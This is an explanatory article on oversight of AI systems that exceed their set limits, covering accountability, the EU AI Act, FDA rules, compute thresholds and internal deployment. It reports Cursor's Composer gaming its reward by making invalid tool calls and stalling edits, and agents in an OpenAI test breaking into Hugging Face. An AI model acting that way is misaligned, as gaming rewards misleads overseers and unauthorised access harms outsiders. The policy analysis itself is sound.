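# Oversight of AI systems that exceed the limits set on them

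## Limits on AI systems and how they come to be exceeded

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking that AI systems stay within the limits people have set for them, and holding someone accountable when they do not. Most rules for technology are written for products that have a stated use, do not change after testing, and do only what their owners have authorised. Many AI systems now in use meet none of these conditions. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on general-purpose models, which have no single declared use and can perform many tasks and be built into many products.

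A model's developer trains it, and its deployer puts it to use in a product or organisation. One company may do both. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions) that determine how it responds. A system's scope is the range of tasks, users, settings and actions intended or permitted for it.

### Four kinds of limit

The limits on an AI system can be based on its declared purpose, a capability threshold in a company's policy, the permissions an agent holds, or the version of the system that testers examined.

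A declared purpose is the provider's statement of what a product is for, and much product-safety law depends on it. *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI* (Brookings Institution, 2024) gives a clear example: a model that helps a bank decide on loans. It takes a fixed set of inputs and predicts whether an applicant will repay, and hardly anyone would try to use it for medical advice or a ranking of local coffee shops. By contrast, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points to OpenAI's GPT-4, which writes text, handles images, holds spoken conversations and debugs code, all without any basic change to the underlying model. If nobody declares a purpose for such a model, this kind of limit does not exist, and a tester cannot say which of these uses fall outside it.

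Use of an AI system also spreads to other tasks and people. In a hiring example from Brookings, an employer can instruct a chatbot to screen applications, which is roughly what older prediction models did. A colleague may use it to summarise interview notes, the candidate to write a cover letter, and a former manager to write the reference. Only the companies that run the models have the logs that would give a broad picture of such uses.

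Developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds and state which safeguards each one triggers. A threshold might be the point at which a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Once a model crosses it, the developer must add the safeguards, so the limit fails if the developer does not add them or if nobody notices the crossing. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes how a crossing could go unnoticed with a hypothetical model that keeps learning in use. An audit measures the model's abilities before release, and a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory then uses the model in ways that slowly increase those abilities.

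An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as running code or using websites. Whoever runs it decides which files, accounts and networks it may access. But an agent may be able to enter a system without permission. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the evaluation organisation METR reported the following month.

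A test result holds only for the version of the model that was tested. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a technical paper on updating models after release, a released model accumulates a benchmark report, a red-team review (a deliberate attempt to make the model misbehave), integration tests and, increasingly, an outside body's sign-off. Each of these applies to one specific set of weights.

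An AI system can change while its weights stay the same. In March and April 2026 Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant, none of which touched the weights. One, added on April 16, was an instruction to be less wordy. Combined with other changes, it made the assistant's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. Users had been complaining for six weeks by then, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its own account that neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problem at first. A certificate for the weights would have stayed correct throughout, but a buyer could have learned little about the product from it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a modern AI system is rarely one model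 on its own, so a benchmark score for the model gives a narrow view of the whole system.

### Choosing not to constrain and failing to constrain

Developers build general-purpose models without a narrow scope, which is different from setting a limit that the system then exceeds.

Some AI models can do many different tasks partly because of how they are trained. Developers hide words in a very large body of text and train the model to fill them in, a method called self-supervision. The model thereby forms an internal representation of language that it can also use for many tasks it was not trained on. Wang and colleagues note, however, that some developers use self-supervision for systems with one specific task. The company still decides whether to release a model without a defined scope.

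The claimed benefits of general-purpose models are largely economic. A bank that wants a new kind of prediction from a task-specific model usually has to build another model from scratch. With a general-purpose model, it can write a new instruction or fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the new task, which doesn't require knowing how the developer built the original. Wang and colleagues link this modularity to specialisation and an efficient division of labour. They also estimate that training a large general-purpose model takes, on average, roughly 100 times the computing power of earlier systems, which is a strong reason to spread the cost over many uses. Brookings adds that people with no experience of programming or machine learning can use these models.

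General-purpose models are harder to test than models built for one task. Testers of a lending model know what a correct answer is and can define the range of inputs it will receive, and a second team can repeat their measurements. Wang and colleagues argue that none of this is true of a general-purpose model, and that scores for general abilities are often poor predictors of performance on a particular job.

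*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two failures to constrain an AI model at Cursor, a company that makes a programming assistant. Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Composer's tool calls, for instance to read a file, are sometimes invalid, and the engineers at first discarded those examples. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. At another point it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Left alone, that habit makes the rate of editing fall steeply. Cursor detected this through monitoring, and the engineers changed the reward.

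Nobody at Cursor wanted either behaviour. The engineers had set a constraint, but it had a loophole. Both examples come from the company's own account, which can include only the failures it noticed.

Many cases involve both a deliberate choice and a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues describe developers who race one another to release, relying on tests that cannot fully anticipate what people will do with a system. A company that releases on those terms chooses to accept some harms it did not look for, without choosing any particular one. A company can give its reasons for a choice before release, and others can dispute them, but an overseer can respond to a failure only after it is discovered. Often an overseer can tell whether a choice or a failure occurred only from the developer's internal records.

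### Three senses of "learning"

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). A deployed learning system is one whose behaviour keeps changing after deployment. People who say such a system "learns" may mean that the developer updates it, that it remembers its users, or that its weights change continuously.

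To update a model, the developer collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. The version in service does not learn from the people who talk to it. The time between updates varies enormously. To update its Composer model, Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and deploys it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. This still counts as updating by the developer, because every version is tested before release. But an outside reviewer who needed a week could be reporting on a version that Cursor had since replaced about thirty times.

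A memory feature stores information about a user and adds it to the context, the text the model reads before it answers, without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings in ChatGPT, one for details the user has explicitly asked it to keep and another that draws on past chats. In April 2025 OpenAI added a process it calls dreaming, which curates memories from the chat history in the background without being asked. Memories can also influence later updates, because OpenAI may train new models on chats and saved memories if the user has left the relevant setting on, though by default it does not do so for its business and education customers.

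Stored experience can change how a system works as well as what it knows. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a small language model 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database, and let it reread records of its earlier attempts. With the weights frozen, the best version of this method raised the success rate from 28.8 to 49.4 percent. The agent looked things up less often, but it also frequently skipped inspecting and verifying the current task. Adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised the success rate to 51.6 percent and restored some of the checking. The study tested only one small model, so its results may not hold for larger ones. Still, most of the gain came without any change to the weights, so a reviewer cannot confirm that a system's behaviour is unchanged by checking only its weights.

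In continual learning, a model adjusts its own weights while people use it, so it has no separate versions. Developers hold back from this, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, because hostile users could easily push such a model into racism, and with enough updates even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. The damage would also be hard to reverse. Someone can delete a harmful memory, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative knows of no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

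Updates and memory are common in AI products in 2026, but few products change their weights continuously. Wilf-Townsend wrote that, as of December 2025, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. In May, Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) still described most systems as static between releases, with programming tools as an early exception. The article covered Trajectory, a start-up that periodically retrains open-source models on the failures its business clients encounter. By November, Mirtaheri and colleagues cited a few systems that train during deployment, although developers still mainly use such methods before deployment.

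Retraining on live use still happens in steps, but deployers as well as developers can now do it. Dotson (2026) reported that same month, in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models*, that Microsoft lets customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, apply reinforcement learning to supported models with their own data.

### Accountability and four questions

A limit has little effect unless someone is accountable for it. "Accountability" is often used as loose praise for good government, but Mark Bovens gave it a narrower meaning in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union, and scholars of AI have since adopted his definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum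 can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens argued that accountability requires the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, because that possibility separates being held to account from handing out information at will. Some scholars disagree and hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens preferred the word "consequences" because it covers ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still secure redress, and bad publicity, which can end a career. The body that hears the account need not impose the consequences itself, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister.

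Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because no particular forum has to examine what an actor publishes. An AI company that posts its test results is being transparent, but its accountability depends on who can question it about them. Voluntary arrangements are harder to classify. Bovens accepted that an actor can impose the obligation on itself, as with a voluntary audit, but he also required that it feel bound to come forward, and a company that can drop its promise at any time is barely bound.

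Two works apply the definition to AI. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) interprets Bovens as leaving four parameters for each framework to specify, including the circumstances in which the actor owes an explanation. *LAAF* (2026), which covers applications built on language models, requires an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications to all be present. Including standards explicitly is useful because a forum needs something to judge conduct against. For AI systems, the standard can be a purpose, a threshold, a permission or a tested version.

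Bovens's definition yields four questions to put to any mechanism of oversight:

- Who must report? There has to be an identifiable actor under an obligation, and with AI the developer and the deployer may each point to the other.
- To whom? A specific forum has to receive the account, since publication to the world at large leaves nobody in charge of reading it.
- On what evidence? The forum must be able to challenge the information it receives, which is difficult when the company under scrutiny holds all the logs.
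- With what consequence? Somebody, though not necessarily the forum, must be able to act on a bad answer.

An accountability gap exists where harm or risk arises and nobody has to explain it, or nobody can impose consequences. Anthropic's handling of the Claude Code complaints shows that accountability can be partial. The company reported to its users and the public, using evidence it had gathered itself. It faced complaints and bad publicity, which Bovens would count as informal consequences, and it voluntarily reset its subscribers' usage limits. This may be enough for a fault that made a programming assistant worse at programming, because dissatisfied customers can leave, but that remedy is not available to people who are harmed by an agent and were never customers.

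## Rules that depend on a system's declared purpose

Product-safety law usually regulates a product according to the use its manufacturer declares. That use puts the product in a risk class, which determines what the manufacturer must do before and after selling it. The European Union's AI Act and the US rules on medical devices both follow this pattern. Both are hard to apply to a chatbot that has no declared medical use but that many people turn to when they feel depressed or anxious.

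### From purpose to duties in the AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. This is often the model's developer, but it can be another company that has built a product on the model. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documentation all count as evidence, so a provider cannot easily deny intending a use that it advertises.

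Under Article 6, a system can enter the high-risk class in two ways, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain:

- It belongs to a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device. The system must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must be of a kind that requires assessment by an outside body.
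- Its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, a list that includes uses in hiring, education and border control.

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and keep monitoring it after sale. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions. Providers classify their own systems, and market surveillance authorities supervise them.

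None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Act originally set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Its preamble attributes the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. A system already on the market when the duties begin will stay exempt until its design changes significantly. That test is hard to apply to a product that its developer updates every few weeks.

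The Act's definition does not settle what happens when a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything. In its draft guidelines, the Commission proposes to treat high-risk uses as part of such a system's intended purpose if the marketing, terms of service and documentation do not consistently exclude them, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. The whole system would then be high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission consulted on them until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

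Under Article 25, a deployer that modifies a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The fine for breaching those duties can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called these provisions a "massive time bomb". CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, written before the Omnibus, considers a company whose licence for Microsoft's Copilot forbids screening job applications, but where one employee uses it to sort CVs anyway. It is unclear whether this alone would make the company a high-risk provider, and its managers may not know about it.

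### Intended use in US medical device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if, among other things, someone intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that the agency looks for the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. What the company writes and advertises can show this intent, but so can the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. A product could therefore be a medical device even if the company avoids the word "therapy".

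Much mental-health software falls outside the FDA's review for other reasons. The statute excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The agency also chooses not to enforce the rules against some low-risk devices. Its examples include an app that gives people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises.

The remaining devices fall into three risk classes. Makers of the riskiest must show that their device is itself safe and effective, while makers of many moderate-risk devices can instead show that theirs is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI (which produces new text or images) for a mental-health condition. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices without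 AI. Tens of thousands of mental-health apps were on sale, most as wellness products that the agency had never reviewed.

### A general chatbot used for mental-health support

Suppose a company markets a chatbot for writing, studying and everyday questions. Its terms of service state that it does not give medical advice. But many users describe their depression to it and ask what to do.

Annex III of the EU AI Act does not list emotional support or therapy, so this use does not make the chatbot high-risk. The chatbot does not qualify as a regulated product either. EU medical device law also depends on what the manufacturer intends, and the European Commission says the AI Act does not extend existing product laws to new products.

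The Act has a test based on consequences, but it applies only to components of regulated products. A component can count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health, whatever its purpose. The Commission's example is software designed to save energy by making a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software qualifies if a fault in it could cause carbon monoxide to form. The Commission also counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health. A chatbot's bad advice could cause such trauma, but the test doesn't apply to the chatbot because it is not part of a regulated product.

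The company must still tell people that they are talking to an AI system. This duty comes from Article 50, which the Omnibus left largely on schedule. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the start date as 2 August 2026. Separate duties may apply to the underlying model. If the same company built both the model and the chatbot, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises it. But the office has no high-risk assessment of the mental-health use to examine, because the company is not required to write one.

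The chatbot could become high-risk for an unrelated reason. If the company's materials present it as suitable for any office task and never exclude hiring, the draft guidelines would treat hiring as part of its purpose. Its provider would then have to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which might include the conversations about depression. The company could avoid this by excluding hiring clearly and consistently.

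US device law probably imposes no duties on the company while it makes no medical claims. The FDA could try to prove medical intent from the chatbot's design, for example if it offered a "therapist" character that led users through a course of treatment. Medical intent would be harder to prove for a chatbot that only answers sympathetically when a user mentions feeling low.

A disclaimer has limited force in both systems. The FDA treats it as one piece of evidence about intent, which the product's design may contradict. Under the Commission's draft, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. A warning about medical advice would do little to protect a company whose adverts showed a patient recovering from depression with the chatbot's help.

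Disclaimers have a larger effect on the company's customers. If a European clinic offers the chatbot to its patients as a treatment for depression, the clinic has given it a medical purpose. If medical device law requires an outside assessment of that product, the chatbot becomes high-risk and Article 25 makes the clinic its provider. As adopted in 2024, the article also requires the original provider to give the new one information and technical access, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer with a sufficiently clear exclusion can therefore withhold its documentation, even though the clinic has taken on the provider's duties. A US start-up that sold the same model as a treatment for depression would also have made a medical device, and would need the FDA's authorisation.

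### The FDA's meeting of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, began by limiting the discussion to products intended as medical devices, which excluded broadly available AI tools such as general chatbots.

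The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered a hypothetical app that would use a language model to provide therapy, on prescription, to adults with major depressive disorder who were not seeing a therapist. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that members expected the app to give people earlier and broader access to therapy, particularly in rural areas. They worried that it might invent answers or miss signs of distress that a human therapist would notice. They wanted a clinician to evaluate each patient before prescribing the app, and they doubted that trials should compare its users only with people on a waiting list. They also thought that its maker should keep its function from shifting away from the intended use after release.

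The FDA then asked about selling the app without a prescription, letting it diagnose depression by itself, and extending it to several conditions related to sadness. Members saw more danger at each step. They did not think current AI systems could reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicide risk, and they were strongly uncomfortable with children using such an app without a clinician. Craven (2025) reported in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that some members seemed shocked by the questions and at times lost for words.

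A general chatbot already has many of the features that alarmed them. People can use it without a prescription or diagnosis and can raise any condition. Several speakers at the public hearing pointed to this contrast. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin presented evidence that language models can reinforce delusions and respond unsafely to people who mention suicide. Diana Zuckerman, president of the health research group NCHR, argued that the line between wellness tools and medical devices is unsound because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

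Thomas Hull spoke for Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness app called Ash for stress and relationship problems. He argued that existing FDA rules deal with the main risks of such products, and that people turn to AI because they cannot get other help. Ash repeatedly notifies users that it cannot diagnose them. These notices may well keep its intended use clear, but Zuckerman doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings.

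In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. Guidance can change which products the agency chooses not to regulate, but the statutory definition of a device still depends on intended use. The statute's exclusion for decision support covers software that advises health professionals, so it would not apply to a chatbot that talks directly to patients.

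### The dispute over general-purpose AI

The EU argued over rules of this kind while it was writing the AI Act. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the problem to a Commission white paper of February 2020, which tied risk to a system's sector and intended use. Four months later, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose. The Commission kept this approach in its proposal of April 2021. Boine and Rolnick think the Commission still had in mind statistical tools like COMPAS, which US courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Such a tool has one use, and much of the harm it can do depends on its data and where people apply it.

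ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the gap obvious, and legislators added provisions on general-purpose AI late in the process. Boine and Rolnick compare this to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The final Act of June 2024 still classified systems as high-risk based on their intended purpose, and set separate duties for general-purpose models.

Industry argued during the negotiations that tools without a specific purpose should stay outside the high-risk rules, and that whoever chooses a risky use should carry the duties. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, made a version of this argument in an article published by CEE Legal Matters. A provider can reply that it never designed its system for a high-risk use, which is different from failing to prevent one.

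The argument that duties should follow the choice of use is persuasive when the customer is an organisation. The clinic knows its patients and can have a clinician check on them, while the developer cannot see how the clinic makes its decisions. But when someone uses the chatbot at home, the person who chooses the use is also the person at risk. The Act rightly does not count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so under this approach nobody would have a duty in the case that caused the concern.

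Critics replied that the purpose test rewards companies for leaving the purpose open. US device law supports their point. A company that claims its chatbot treats depression has to give the FDA clinical evidence, while one that makes no such claim can offer much the same conversations without any. Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth built a therapy chatbot, Therabot, on material written by experts and tested it in a randomised trial, with staff monitoring the messages in near real time. Device law requires nothing comparable of a general chatbot.

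The Commission's draft guidelines would remove much of this reward for silence in the EU, but only for uses that the law already treats as high-risk. If a provider said nothing about hiring, its system would be classed as high-risk. Saying nothing about mental health would still not make the system high-risk under Annex III, which does not list that use.

The critics also complained that deployers would have duties they could not fulfil. The clinic would be responsible for training data it has never seen and a model it cannot inspect, and the developer's disclaimer might cancel the clinic's right to the documents. Andrew Trister, chief medical and scientific officer of the health company Verily, told the FDA committee that deployers rather than developers typically bear the liability for clinical AI. A careful clinic might decide not to offer the chatbot, but its patients could still use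 the public version at home, without a clinician.

Making developers answer for every foreseeable use would also have drawbacks. They cannot run a clinical trial for each thing a person might ask, and the easiest way to comply might be to make their systems refuse to talk to anyone who sounds distressed, including some people who have nowhere else to go.

The European Union used a narrower approach in the Omnibus when it banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers any system for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The provider of a general image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban by declaring no purpose. A similar rule could require chatbot providers to take reasonable measures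 against foreseeable harm to people in a mental-health crisis. It would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can usually recognise a forbidden image, but clinicians may disagree about whether a particular reply to a depressed person was harmful.

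## Duties that attach to the model, and use inside the company

Legislators can regulate a model that has no declared purpose by tying duties to its scale. The developer of a sufficiently large model then has the same duties whether people use it for hiring, homework or emotional support. The usual measure of scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU, California and New York all use it.

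### The thresholds

The EU AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidance, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video (SCL, *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, 2025).

The upper tier is for models "with systemic risk", whose unusual capabilities could do widespread damage to, for example, public health or security. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also place a smaller model in this tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters (the model's weights) and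 the size and quality of the training data.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would therefore be exempt from the main duties. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each model they release, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect the law's whistleblower protections.

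New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two thresholds. The stricter version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated both provisions away and signed the law in December 2025. The law still goes further than California's in some respects. Developers must describe their safety measures "in detail", register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and help pay for that office. The maximum fine for a repeated violation is $3 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

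### Estimating the compute of one model

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only those parameters count.

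Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a company trains a model using 7.2 × 10^25 operations. This is about seven times the EU threshold for systemic risk but below the threshold in California and New York. The company then uses another 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.02 × 10^26. California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material changes, so the model is now a frontier model under that law.

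| Rule | Threshold | After the main training run | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23 operations | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | Presumed | Presumed |
| SB 53 and RAISE, frontier model | 10^26 operations | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 53 and RAISE, main duties | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Covered if revenue is high enough |

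Under SB 53, a company is also a frontier developer if it has started training a model and intends to pass the threshold. If this company planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it became a frontier developer when training began.

The threshold for the EU's bottom tier, 10^23 operations, is low. By the same formula, a model with only one billion parameters, the size that BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025) mentions as a rough guide, would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

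### Where compute misjudges capability

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, while a model's capabilities become clear only later. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, says that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market.

A model that improves after its main training run can be more capable than its training compute suggests. Reinforcement learning adds to that compute, but the thresholds count every operation equally, even if a reinforcement learning operation improves the model far more than one in the main run. A developer can also improve the model without adding any training compute, by giving it new tools, letting it reason for longer before it answers, or letting it reread records of its earlier attempts, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did.

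Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually excludes increasingly capable models. The Commission must amend the EU thresholds when technical progress requires it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. California also has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

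A compute threshold can also cover a mediocre model if its developer used a great deal of compute to train it. The EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and Article 52 lets the provider argue that its model exceptionally poses none. SB 53 has no such procedure.

Another problem arises when one company modifies another's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the second company becomes a provider of the model only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. After its main run, the model in the example has a threshold of 2.4 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use 2 × 10^25 operations to make the model better at hacking without becoming its provider, even though the Act presumes that a new model poses systemic risk at half that amount.

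### What covered developers must do

The EU duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the duties that cover every provider, mostly from Article 53. A provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Free open-source models are exempt from the first two unless they pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

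activeMind.legal's *Article 55* sets out further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must also protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents.

The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Commission had independent experts write a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act. Signatories can show the Commission that they comply by following the Code.

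The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory first writes a framework that describes how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept. For each model, it then examines at least four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

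A signatory to the Code works out how each danger might arise, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It should proceed only if it finds every risk acceptable by criteria it set in advance. It then sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision. Because the signatory chooses the criteria, the Code sets the order of the steps more firmly than the level of safety.

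Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. As of January 2026, Meta had refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed.

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to have a framework, but they must publish theirs. It must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change,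 and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

When a large frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

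Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) contrasts this public disclosure with the EU's system, in which companies report to regulators. California's Attorney General can also sue a company that breaks its own framework. The law partly addresses Bovens's doubt about promises that a company can drop at will, because a company that abandons a commitment must at least publish the change. But the maximum fine is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

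### Use inside the company

Much of this reporting begins when a company releases a model. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within its own organisation, before or instead of releasing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release.

Internal versions of a model can be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research. An internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, modify experimental code and start training runs, which is useful for automating AI research. OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month it said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached this goal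 by its own measurements. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Mistakes in this work can affect later public models. They can also harm outsiders directly, as when agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face.

SB 53 imposes several duties that cover internal use:

- A large frontier developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.
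- The framework must also cover how the company reviews its risk assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from theft.
- The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- No frontier developer may punish employees responsible for critical safety risks if they have good reason to report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

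The RAISE Act has nearly the same duties on internal use but no equivalent protection for employees, according to Kwon and Casper. In the EU, Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the Code applies throughout the model's life, including before release. These rules clearly cover a model that a company is preparing to sell, but it is less clear that they cover one it keeps for itself.

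Kwon and Casper identify three structural gaps in these laws: their scope is unclear, assessments cannot keep up with changing systems, and regulators lack information. The legal texts support much of this argument, but some gaps are narrower than Kwon and Casper suggest and others are wider.

### Unclear scope

The EU AI Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is a model combined with other components, such as tools and an interface. The Act applies to a system when its provider puts it into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". For a general-purpose model, Article 2 mentions only placing it on the market, so a company could argue that a model it never sells has not been placed on the market.

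Pistillo finds this argument unconvincing. To do useful work inside a company, a model usually needs tools and permissions, and adding them makes it part of a system. The Act's preamble treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An exception applies to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk, so on that reading the Act covers the most capable internal models.

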